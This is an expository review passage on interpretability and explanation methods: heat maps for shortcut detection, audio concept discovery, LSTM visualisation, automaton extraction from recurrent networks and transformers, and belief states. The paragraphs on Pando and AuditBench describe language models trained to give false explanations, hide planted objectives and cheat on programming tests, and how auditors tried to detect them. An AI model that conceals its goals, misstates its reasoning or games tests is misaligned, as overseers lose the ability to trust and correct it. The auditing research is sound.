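They then compared four methods' heat maps for images with the tag to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for two random images. For the hand X-rays, maps from the network that relied on the tag scored 0.65–0.81, so the methods did find the tag. But maps from the normal network scored 0.46–0.61, although it ignored the tag. For the dogs, the gradient map was closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that the normal network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

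Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Participants saw a heat map, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, scores from a method called TCAV, or no explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes. For a network that relied on a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three explanations. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 with TCAV and stayed at 3 with the other two explanations. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but only the group with both a warning and TCAV rejected the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic, arguing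 that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

A newer approach describes the highlighted parts in words, so the user does not have to know what to look for. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They first compared each classifier's performance on clips with and without the accompanying sound to test whether it had learned the shortcut.

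To explain the predictions, the researchers silenced random 0.1-second segments of each clip and fitted a second model to predict the classifier's output from which segments were silenced, much as LIME does with words. They kept the most important 10% of each clip, had six audio-language models describe it, and used a language model to find concepts that recurred across 30 clips. A concept counted if at least three of the six models supported it. Recall in the table is the share of clips classified correctly, averaged over clips with and without the target.

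| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the accompanying sound | Recall without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Continuous sound |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

Recall fell significantly for four of the five classifiers, and the procedure clearly identified the shortcut for three of them. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and no clock appeared among its concepts. This is evidence, though from only one case, that the procedure does more than list the sounds in a clip. The bird result is less certain because the clips with wind were different recordings from those without, and a classifier trained without wind also did better on the windy ones (84.5%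 against 76.2%). Some of the fall in recall may therefore come from differences between the recordings.

The procedure also found the concepts "beep" and "explosion" for an applause classifier trained without laughter. Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to the audio-language models misclassifying applause, and "beep" to music that the silencing had cut short. They suggest that unexpected concepts can reveal further shortcuts in the data, but a user would need to test whether the classifier relied on them.

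### Looking for a shortcut in single neurons

Explanation tools can also examine the units inside a network. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) studied skin cancer classifiers whose training images included a real shortcut. Coloured patches appeared beside 47% of the benign growths and none of the malignant ones. Pasting patches into test images of malignant growths reduced the accuracy of one network, ResNet18, from 57% to 37%.

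To find where the network encoded the patch, Le and colleagues made a heat map for each unit in the last layer before the output and measured what share of the highlighted area lay on the patch. This "neuron spurious score" ranged from 0 to 0.8. Disconnecting the units that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant growths with patches only from 37% to 40%, which suggests that those units were not mainly responsible for the shortcut. Retraining just the final classification step on balanced data raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images to 71%. The average spurious score barely changed (0.40 to 0.39), so the network could still encode the patch while relying on it less.

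The score was also misleading when comparing network designs. A vision transformer had a lower average score than ResNet18 (0.23 against 0.40), but did worse on its worst-affected group (16% against 37%). Its units' heat maps were more spread out, so its lower score did not mean that it relied less on the patch. Le and colleagues calculated the score with GradCAM, an attribution method, so the score may share the weaknesses of the heat maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested.

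### Language models with planted rules and behaviours

Users can ask a language model to explain its own decisions, which complicates tests of explanation tools. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input had ten fields, and a hidden rule used between one and four of them. Some copies learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. Another language model then saw ten of a copy's decisions, with or without a tool's results, and tried to predict the copy's other decisions.

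For copies that had learned no explanation, accuracy was 75.0% without a tool, 77.9% with gradients and 79.7% with relevance patching, a related method. Accuracy was no better with sparse autoencoders (74.9%), with circuit tracing (73.3%), which maps the paths by which features affect the output, or with the logit lens (74.6%), which converts intermediate activations into word predictions. Asking the copies to explain their rule gave 81.8% accuracy when they stated the true rule, better than any tool, but 73.1% when they stated a false one, slightly worse than relying on the ten decisions alone.

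When Zhong and colleagues examined the scores directly, they found that whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the relevance patching scores, after allowing for the field's identity and value. For the logit lens, this figure was 2%, while the field's identity accounted for 47%. The logit lens was mostly detecting what the input was about, which would have been much the same under any rule.

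Audits of language models with planted behaviours are a less controlled but more realistic test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 audit, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, across 56 language models and trained the models not to admit them. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone, and in 58.0% when another model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though on one model they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 to 8 runs out of 16. The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the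 input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

### Whether planted cues are too simple

One objection to all these tests is that natural shortcuts are often messier than planted ones. A made-up word that always determines the label should be easier to find than many weak clues spread across a text. Zhong and colleagues accept that their rules are simplified, but argue that a tool's failures are still informative. A tool that cannot help people identify a short rule about ten labelled fields is unlikely to succeed in a real audit, where nobody has a list of the possible causes.

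This reply is convincing when the planted cue is simpler and the network is otherwise ordinary, but it is weaker for Hao's networks, whose saturated units may have made them unusually hard to explain. It also doesn't show that a tool that finds a simple cue will find a more complex one. The gradient found made-up words in BERT almost perfectly, but that is little reason to trust it to find a shortcut involving sentence structure. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that a behaviour planted through brief extra training may leave clearer traces than one that develops naturally.

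Bastings and colleagues suggest that a developer plant a cue of the suspected kind in the real dataset, train the same type of network on the modified data, and choose the tool that finds the cue most reliably. The developer still has to guess what kind of shortcut to plant.

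## Visual tools for the hidden states of recurrent text models

A researcher with no particular shortcut in mind can examine what a network's units respond to. Recurrent networks suit this approach because each layer holds everything it retains about the text so far in one list of numbers, which the researcher can plot character by character.

### Cells that track quotation marks and line length

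Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). An LSTM stores information in memory cells, each of which holds one number. At every step, the network updates a cell's value c by the rule

cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁ + i × g

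Here g is a proposed change, and the gates f and i, both between 0 and 1, control how much of the old value is kept and how much of the change is added. If f stays at 1 and i stays at 0, a cell keeps its value indefinitely, so it could in principle record that a quotation has opened. It was unclear whether ordinary training on real text would produce such a cell.

The researchers coloured each character by a cell's activation and looked for patterns. One cell started each line at a high value and fell slowly until the next line break, so its value indicated how long the line was. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and one became more active as the code was indented more deeply. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training traced errors back through at most 100. It had probably developed on short quotations and then also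 worked on longer ones.

Most cells had no readable role. Karpathy's informal estimate was that about 5% did.

Karpathy and colleagues also compared the LSTM with a model that used only the last 20 characters. Line breaks in *War and Peace* come about every 70 characters, and the LSTM was clearly better at predicting them. In the Linux code, its advantage in predicting a closing brace was small when the matching opening brace was within 20 characters and larger when it was farther back. The LSTM was therefore using information from more than 20 characters back, but the comparison does not show that this information came from the readable cells. The researchers could have tested that by giving the line-length cell a false value and checking whether the network predicted a line break too early.

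Studying the errors revealed a pattern the network had not learned. If it failed to predict the letters of a name such as "Mary" the first time the name appeared, it almost always made the same errors the second time, although the first mention should have helped. Coloured text helps show what a cell tracks, but it would not easily have revealed this failure.

Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, describe similar work on GPS records of driving, in which some units responded to changes of speed and possible GPS failures. They warn that a single unit may not mean much on its own, because information in the higher layers of a network is often spread over a group of units.

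### Finding groups of cells with LSTMVis

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, an interactive tool for studying such groups. The user starts with a guess about what the network tracks, such as noun phrases, and selects a span of text that fits it. The tool then finds the cells that are "on" throughout the span, meaning their values never fall below a threshold the user sets. A cell with values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 over three words is on if the threshold is 0.3, but not if it is 0.6. The user can also require the cells to be off just before or after the span, which excludes cells that are on almost everywhere.

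Next, the tool searches the rest of the text for spans where the same cells are on. If the selection picked out cells 2, 5 and 9, a span with all three ranks above a span with only 2 and 5. Among spans with the same overlap, those with fewer other cells on rank higher. The tool displays the best 50 matches and can colour the words by labels such as part of speech. If the user selected a noun phrase, matches that are nearly all noun phrases support the guess, while a mixture of phrase types counts against it.

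Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an LSTM trained on an artificial language of brackets nested up to four deep, with digits giving the current depth. They selected "(4", the start of a stretch at the fourth level. Several cells were on in this selection, and the tool's matches were other fourth-level stretches of varying lengths. The cells were also on in an empty pair of brackets, so they were not just responding to the digit 4.

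They then trained an LSTM, without grammatical labels, to predict the next word in newspaper text. They selected the phrase "a very marked improvement" and required the cells to turn off at "improvement". The matches shown were all noun phrases, though they started with different words. When they selected "has invited", the beginning of a verb phrase, the tool returned various verb phrases.

LSTMVis cannot confirm or refute such a guess, as its developers point out, so they checked this one separately. They recorded which cells were on for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled part of the text, and plotted these patterns in two dimensions. The two kinds of phrase formed largely separate groups. This is better evidence than the 50 matches, because the tool had chosen those for their similarity to the selection. It shows that the cells encode the difference between the two kinds of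 phrase, but not that the network uses this difference to predict words.

Using the tool, Strobelt and colleagues also confirmed that readable single cells are rare in text models, apart from cells for quotes, brackets and commas. Readable cells were easier to find in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where some turned on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved.

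### Tracing a translation error with Seq2Seq-Vis

Sequence-to-sequence models, such as translation models, turn one sequence into another. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) built *Seq2Seq-Vis*, a tool that shows each stage of this process. In one example, a German sentence meant "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets", but the model left out the word "dunkel" (dark) and its translation ended "when it gets to the streets". The table shows how a user could look for the stage that failed.

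| Stage | What happens | What the user finds |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The model computes a state for each German word in its context | The state for "dunkel" is close to states for similar uses of the word |
| Decoding | The model computes a state for the English words written so far | The states at "gets" and "streets" are close to states that preceded "dark", "darker" or "darkness" |
| Attention | The model weights the German words by their relevance to the next English word | After "gets", the weight on "dunkel" is very high |
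| Prediction | The model gives each possible next word a probability | "To" is slightly more likely than "dark" |
| Search | The program keeps a few of the most likely partial translations and extends them | It never considers a translation with "dark" |

The first two checks use a nearest-neighbour search. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that people can't interpret directly, so the tool compares it with stored states from 50,000 training sentences and displays the sentences whose states are closest. If these sentences all use a word in the same sense, the model has probably encoded that sense.

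The user can then make "what if" edits, such as replacing an input word, moving attention to another word or forcing the model to choose a particular output word. In this example, forcing "dark" after "gets" produced the correct translation. The model could complete the sentence once it had that word, which supports the diagnosis that the search had considered too few options. Widening the search would test this directly, and Strobelt and colleagues expected that it would probably work.

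A simpler model, which converted dates to a standard format, shows how the views can be used together. Given "March 21, 2000" and "May 21, 2000", the model's attention for the month focused on the letters that distinguish the two words, "r" and "c" in the first and "y" in the second. After the letters "Ma", the nearest stored states came about equally from March and May, as they should in a model that reads the month correctly, because "Ma" could begin either word.

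### Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs

These tools need access to a model's internal states, which companies that sell translation services rarely provide. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, developed a method that needs only inputs and outputs. It has four steps:

1. A separate network generates variations of the input sentence. It converts the sentence to a list of numbers, changes them slightly at random and converts them back. "Students said they looked forward to his class" might become "Students said they looked around to his class".
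2. The model under study translates every variation.
3. For each word in the original translation, a statistical model estimates how its chance of appearing depends on which of the original input words are present. The estimate has the form P(word j appears) = σ(Σᵢ θᵢⱼφᵢ), where φᵢ is 1 if input word i is still present and 0 otherwise, and σ converts the total to a probability. A large θᵢⱼ means a strong link between input word i and output word j.
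4. The method divides the words into groups so that the links between different groups are as weak as possible. Each group of input and output words is one part of the explanation.

To check the method against a known answer, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied it to a pronunciation dictionary of about 130,000 words, which they treated as a model whose workings they could not see. The dictionary gives the sounds V AW1 AH0 L Z for "vowels", for example, and the method had to work out which letters produced which sounds. As variations of each word, the researchers used other dictionary words that differed from it by at most two edits. On 100 words they had labelled by hand, the method's error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised system trained on the whole dictionary.

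They also planted a false association in a translation model's training data. They added "However" to the start of the English in about 6,000 English–French sentence pairs whose French used informal forms such as "tu", and mixed these with a million pairs without that word. The trained model translated "However, you might think this is good" with "tu", and the method found a strong link between "however" and "tu". Removing "However" made the translation formal, which confirmed that the model had learned the association.

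The method needs so little access to the system being explained that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also used it on a human translator. But it cannot show how a model gets from an input word to an output word. If two words tend to disappear from the variations together, the statistical model also may not reliably identify which one mattered.

### A network that predicts by comparison

Another option is to design a network whose predictions are easier to explain. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, present ProSeNet, which compares each input with a limited set of examples called prototypes. A recurrent network converts the input into a list of numbers e, and its similarity to prototype pᵢ is

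aᵢ = exp(−‖e − pᵢ‖²)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities. For the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", the two closest prototypes were "good food but worst service", with a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1 towards "negative", and "service is really slow", with a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1. Together they contribute 0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1 ≈ 1.8 to the negative score.

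The design reduced accuracy only slightly. ProSeNet classified 95.5% of restaurant reviews correctly, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary LSTM. In classifying proteins, it scored 97.0%, compared with 97.4% for an LSTM that read each sequence in both directions.

Ming and colleagues also asked online participants which of three prototypes was closest in sentiment to a given review. Excluding reviews for which most participants chose "none of the above", ProSeNet's closest prototype matched the most popular answer 61.8% of the time, almost as often as individual participants chose that answer (66.7%).

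The network certainly uses the prototypes, because they are part of its calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards. But a recurrent network computes the similarities, and it is as hard to interpret as any other. A user can see that the network rates two reviews as similar, but not whether it matched their meaning or their punctuation. One prototype for positive reviews, for example, was a string of short compliments with exclamation marks.

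### One neuron with three apparent meanings

People using these tools usually judge by eye whether a set of examples has something in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They ran sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the sentences that most activated a given neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages were about historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had only one of these datasets would have reached a confident but probably wrong conclusion about what the neuron responds to.

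To measure how common the problem was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been chosen by BERT's activations or at random. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons and in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, but they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons. Finding a pattern is therefore poor evidence that a particular neuron has its own meaning. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

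Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, which tends to make the sentences at the extreme of almost any direction resemble each other. The datasets also occupy different regions of activation space, so each has its own group of similar sentences at the extreme. Annotators may also imagine some of the patterns, since some annotators found patterns much more often than others.

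Some patterns were real. The researchers divided each dataset's sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. It did so in all four datasets for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs. The probability of this happening by chance is 1.7% in a single dataset and far below one in a million in four independent ones.

This objection applies less to the cells that Karpathy and colleagues found than to neuron 221. The researchers coloured every character in a passage, so a reader could see where the quotation cell was off as well as on. But a cell that tracks quotations in a novel could still do something else in other kinds of text.

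### Automatic descriptions and how to score them

LSTMVis requires a person to make a guess and inspect the matches, which is impractical for a large transformer. Researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features and have a language model describe each feature from passages that strongly activate it.

Researchers can score a description of a feature by testing how well it predicts the feature's activations on new text. In one method, a second language model uses only the description to estimate how active the feature will be at each word, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. Another method, which needs less computation, gives the model a mix of passages and has it pick out those that activate the feature. The inactive passages matter because a description such as "English text" would fit every active passage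 and still be useless.

The score also depends on where the passages come from. The description "questions about the meaning of a song" might predict neuron 221's strongest activations on Quora, but it would fail on Wikipedia, where the sentences that activate the neuron most are about historical events. A fair test therefore needs varied text, including passages with both weak and strong activations.

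A high score means a description predicts when a feature is active, but only an intervention can show that the feature affects the output. A readable feature also doesn't necessarily help someone predict what a model will do, since sparse autoencoders gave no benefit when Zhong and colleagues tested them on models with hidden decision rules.

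## Networks trained on formal languages and the automata extracted from them

A formal language is a set of strings built from a fixed list of symbols, called an alphabet, with an exact rule that determines which strings belong to it. One example is parity, the set of strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of 1s, which includes 1011 but not 1001. Because the rule is known, researchers can compare what a network has learned with the complete pattern. They can't do this for a model trained on Tolstoy's prose, even if they find a cell they can interpret, because nobody can write down the full pattern behind the prose.

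A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. It has a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a starting state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ, which gives the next state for each state and symbol. A DFA for parity needs only two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches state at every 1, stays in the same state at every 0, and accepts if it finishes in "odd". On 1011 it moves to odd, odd, even and odd, so it accepts.

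Because a formal language is defined by an exact rule, a computer can label as many strings as researchers want, of any length, and any disagreement with the rule is the network's error. A deterministic finite automaton works much like a recurrent network, but it has only a few states, while the network's hidden state can take countless values. If a recurrent network has learned parity, its hidden states should behave as if they belonged to two groups. Extraction methods look for such groups and the transitions between them.

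### Dividing the hidden states into boxes

In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trained a network with four hidden units to accept strings without three 0s in a row. They plotted its hidden states and took the resulting clusters to be the states of a learned automaton.

One method of extracting an automaton from a trained network divides each hidden unit's range into q equal intervals. With N units, this splits the space of hidden states into qᴺ boxes. The method starts in the box that contains the network's initial state, feeds in each symbol and records which box the network moves to. A new box becomes a new state of the automaton, while a box already visited only adds a transition. The search ends when no symbol leads to a new box. A standard procedure then merges states where doing so doesn't change the automaton's output.

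The extracted automaton depends on q, the number of intervals into which each unit's range is divided. Different values of q can produce automata that all classify the training strings correctly but accept different languages, so extraction is ambiguous in the same way as training. Omlin and Giles preferred the smallest q that explained the training data. Network size is a bigger problem, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of units. Two intervals per unit give 256 boxes for eight units, but about a quadrillion for 50. When other researchers later tried the method with q = 2 on such networks, they could not extract a complete automaton in 1,000 seconds, and the partial ones often had over 60,000 states.

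### Extraction with queries and counterexamples

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, instead of dividing the network's state space into fixed boxes in advance. L* works out an unknown deterministic finite automaton (DFA) from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed DFA is correct and, if not, returns a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies wrongly.

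The network can answer membership queries directly, because it classifies any string. Suppose it has learned parity. It rejects the empty string and "0" but accepts "1", so "1" must lead to a different state from the empty string. It accepts "10" and rejects "11", which fits two states, and L* proposes the two-state automaton. In general, L* treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds an ending that the network accepts after one and rejects after the other. (By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest possible DFA has exactly one state for each group of strings that no ending can separate.)

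A network that followed parity only on short strings would lead L* to the same first proposal, so much depends on the equivalence query. Nobody can compare a network and a DFA on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues instead compared the proposed DFA with a simplified version of the network, in which groups of hidden states serve as states:

1. Put all hidden states in one group.
2. Run the DFA and the network side by side on short strings, then longer ones, and record which DFA state goes with which group.
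3. If the two classify a string differently, return it to L* as a counterexample.
4. If one group goes with two different DFA states, find an ending that separates those two states. Add it to the strings that led to the group, and run the results through the network. If the network disagrees with the DFA on any of them, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the group was too coarse, so split it and start the comparison again.
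5. Stop when no conflicts remain or time runs out.

The first split creates many groups, because the method might otherwise stop at a tiny but wrong automaton. Later splits add one group each, so the number of groups grows slowly even if the hidden state has many dimensions. The method checks every counterexample against the network, so each one is genuine. But if the search ends without a conflict, the DFA and the network may still differ on a string the search did not reach.

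Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages that are a common benchmark. It recovered the correct automaton from every network in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on random automata, and the method recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of them within 30 seconds each.

### Perfect test scores on the wrong language

The method also exposed networks that had not learned their language. Weiss and colleagues trained one to accept strings of letters and brackets if the brackets balanced. It classified all roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. No DFA can recognise balanced brackets of unlimited depth, because it would need a separate state for each depth. The automata that L* produced handled brackets up to some depth, and the counterexamples raised this depth one level at a time. The second-to-last counterexample, which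 took about 11 seconds to find, was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Testing random strings for up to 400 seconds found no such error.

Another network was trained to recognise simple email addresses. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method soon showed that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. The test strings did not reveal this because they came from the same generator as the training strings. Weiss and colleagues describe such cases as "annoyingly frequent".

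These counterexamples prove that the network did not learn the intended rule, but not what it learned instead. After 178 seconds, L* had proposed a 134-state automaton for the email network, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random. The network's actual rule may have been too complicated for any small DFA to represent.

### Numerical outputs and very large alphabets

A DFA only accepts or rejects a string, while most sequence models output probabilities. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, therefore extracted weighted automata, which assign a number to each string. Their method uses only the model's outputs. It fills in a finite part of an infinite table that has a row for each beginning u, a column for each ending v, and the model's output for the combined string uv in each cell. The number of linearly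 independent rows in the full table equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that computes the same outputs.

With parity, for example, the output is 1 for strings with an odd number of 1s and 0 for the rest. All beginnings with an even number of 1s therefore have identical rows in the table, as do all beginnings with an odd number, so the automaton has two states. Ayache and colleagues computed part of the table for recurrent networks trained on 48 artificial datasets and two real ones, English verbs and truck fuel consumption. They report that the extracted automata approximated the networks well.

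These methods assume a finite set of symbols, which excludes inputs such as sensor readings. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label the automaton's transitions with ranges of numbers instead of single symbols. The user first divides the possible inputs into classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The method records the network's hidden states on a set of sequences and arranges the sequences in a tree that branches whenever their next inputs fall into different classes. It then merges two points in the tree if both accept or both reject and their hidden states are similar enough.

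To test their extraction method, Slimi and colleagues adapted the seven Tomita grammars to decimal numbers between −10 and 10. For instance, the rule against three 0s in a row became a rule against three negative numbers in a row. The extracted automata had one to four states, and their classifications matched the networks' in every test. But the networks had learned all seven languages perfectly, so the experiment does not show whether the method would reveal a network that had learned the wrong rule. The rules also depended only on which of two ranges each number fell into. Real sensor data would rarely divide so cleanly, and Slimi and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a practical task.

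### Watching an automaton form during training

Extraction can also show when a network learns a rule. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network on parity using every string of up to ten symbols. The network then correctly classified much longer strings, in tests of up to 10,000 symbols. This generalization is surprising because training only reduced the network's errors on the short strings.

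Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after each pass through the training data. They counted each string's hidden state as a state of the automaton and treated almost identical hidden states as one. At first the automaton had only a few states, with random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training string, like a lookup table. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged, every transition led to an existing state, so the automaton could process strings of any length, and the error fell suddenly at all lengths.

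The researchers explain the merging by the fact that a small change in a hidden state usually causes only a small change in the output. Suppose two strings have nearby hidden states and should give the same outputs, both now and after any further symbols. If the network already handles one of them correctly, moving the other's hidden state closer to it reduces the error. In their simplified model, two such states merge if

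C < N × Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is a constant that depends on the network. G is less than 1 and is smaller when the starting weights are smaller. When m is greater than n, merging therefore requires enough data and small enough starting weights. Consistent with this, accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100% in experiments as the researchers increased the data or reduced the starting weights. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged were pairs that should have given the same outputs.

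The final automaton still had far more than two states, but the standard merging procedure reduced it to the two-state parity machine. A network can therefore learn exactly the right rule in a redundant form, and someone who only counted the automaton's states might wrongly conclude that the network had memorised its examples. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour with randomly generated automata. In a small transformer trained on a different task, they found merging in the attention patterns but not in the hidden activations.

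### How transformers imitate automata

A transformer does not carry a state from symbol to symbol, so it is less obvious how it could imitate an automaton. A recurrent network makes 100 successive updates to read 100 symbols, while a transformer may have only a few layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a few layers can be enough. They call a calculation a "shortcut" if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string. This kind of shortcut can be correct on every input, unlike one that uses hospital markers to predict disease.

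One such calculation combines the symbols in pairs. In parity, each 1 means "switch" and each 0 means "stay". For 1011, the first pair combines to "switch" and the second to "stay", and these combine to "switch", so the answer is odd. Each round halves the number of instructions, so 100 symbols take seven rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that this works for any finite automaton, with a number of layers proportional to log T for a string of length T. For many automata, the number of layers does not need to grow with the length. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention adds up all the 1s at once and the rest of the layer works out whether the total is odd.

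Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings from the same source. But on parity, accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of 1s from the 50% used in training, and it fell sharply on longer strings. An LSTM stayed at 100% in both tests.

The likely reason is that the transformers counted the 1s and had learned only which of the usual counts were odd. The number of 1s in a random string of 100 symbols is nearly always between 35 and 65, so a network that has rarely seen a count of 80 may not have learned that 80 is even. Accuracy did depend on the number of 1s, which supports this explanation, but Liu and colleagues did not fully work out the networks' calculations. When they instead trained transformers to write down the state after each symbol and to attend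 mainly to recent positions, the transformers were perfectly accurate on both unusual and longer strings. The focus on recent positions may matter, since the chain-of-thought networks that Yang and colleagues tested could refer back to any step and failed on longer calculations.

More training examples may not be enough for a network to learn the intended pattern. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a mixture of parity strings and simpler ones. Raising the share of parity strings would also have changed the typical string length, so they developed a way to set the number of parity examples without changing the underlying mixture. As this number grew, the transformer's error on the parity part levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.

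Researchers have also adapted automaton extraction to transformers. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first approximates the transformer with a model that, unlike a transformer, updates a state at each symbol, then applies L* to that model. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) object that the resulting states belong to the substitute model rather than the transformer. They applied Weiss and colleagues' method directly to the transformer's activations just before its output. For six languages other than parity, they recovered the intended automaton in 17 of 18 runs. On parity, transformers trained on strings of 32 symbols did no better than chance near the end of strings of 100.

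Adriaensen and Maene also found that a common accuracy measure can give a perfect score to a transformer that has learned the wrong language. The measure is the share of valid strings the model accepts, so a model that accepted every string would score 100%. Transformers trained only on valid strings also did not learn to represent the "garbage" state, which an automaton enters once a string can no longer become valid. Ordinary text models also train mostly on what people write, with few explicit examples of what is impossible.

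### Belief states

Training data are often partly random, so even a perfect model cannot always determine the state of the process that produced them. A hidden Markov model describes such a process with a set of hidden states. At each step, it produces a symbol and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a process that repeats three steps, producing a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who does not know where the sequence started can only assign a probability to the process being at each step. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

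If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, the best possible update after observing symbol x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process produces x and moves from one given state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The table applies this rule to the three-step process.

| Symbols observed | Next step is "0" | Next step is "1" | Next step is random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
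|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After "10" and after "01", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is 0 with probability 1/4 if the sequence began with "10", and is certain to be 0 if it began with "01". A model that treated the two cases as the same would predict the next symbol just as well but do worse on the one after it. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a transformer trained on next-token prediction to keep track of the whole belief state.

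When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. For one such process, Mess3, the theory predicts that the possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3's output and recorded the 64 final-layer activations at each position. They then used linear regression to fit a map, b ≈ Wa + c, from the activations a to the correct belief states b. The mapped points formed the predicted fractal.

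A flexible enough map might produce the fractal from almost anything, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to different inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

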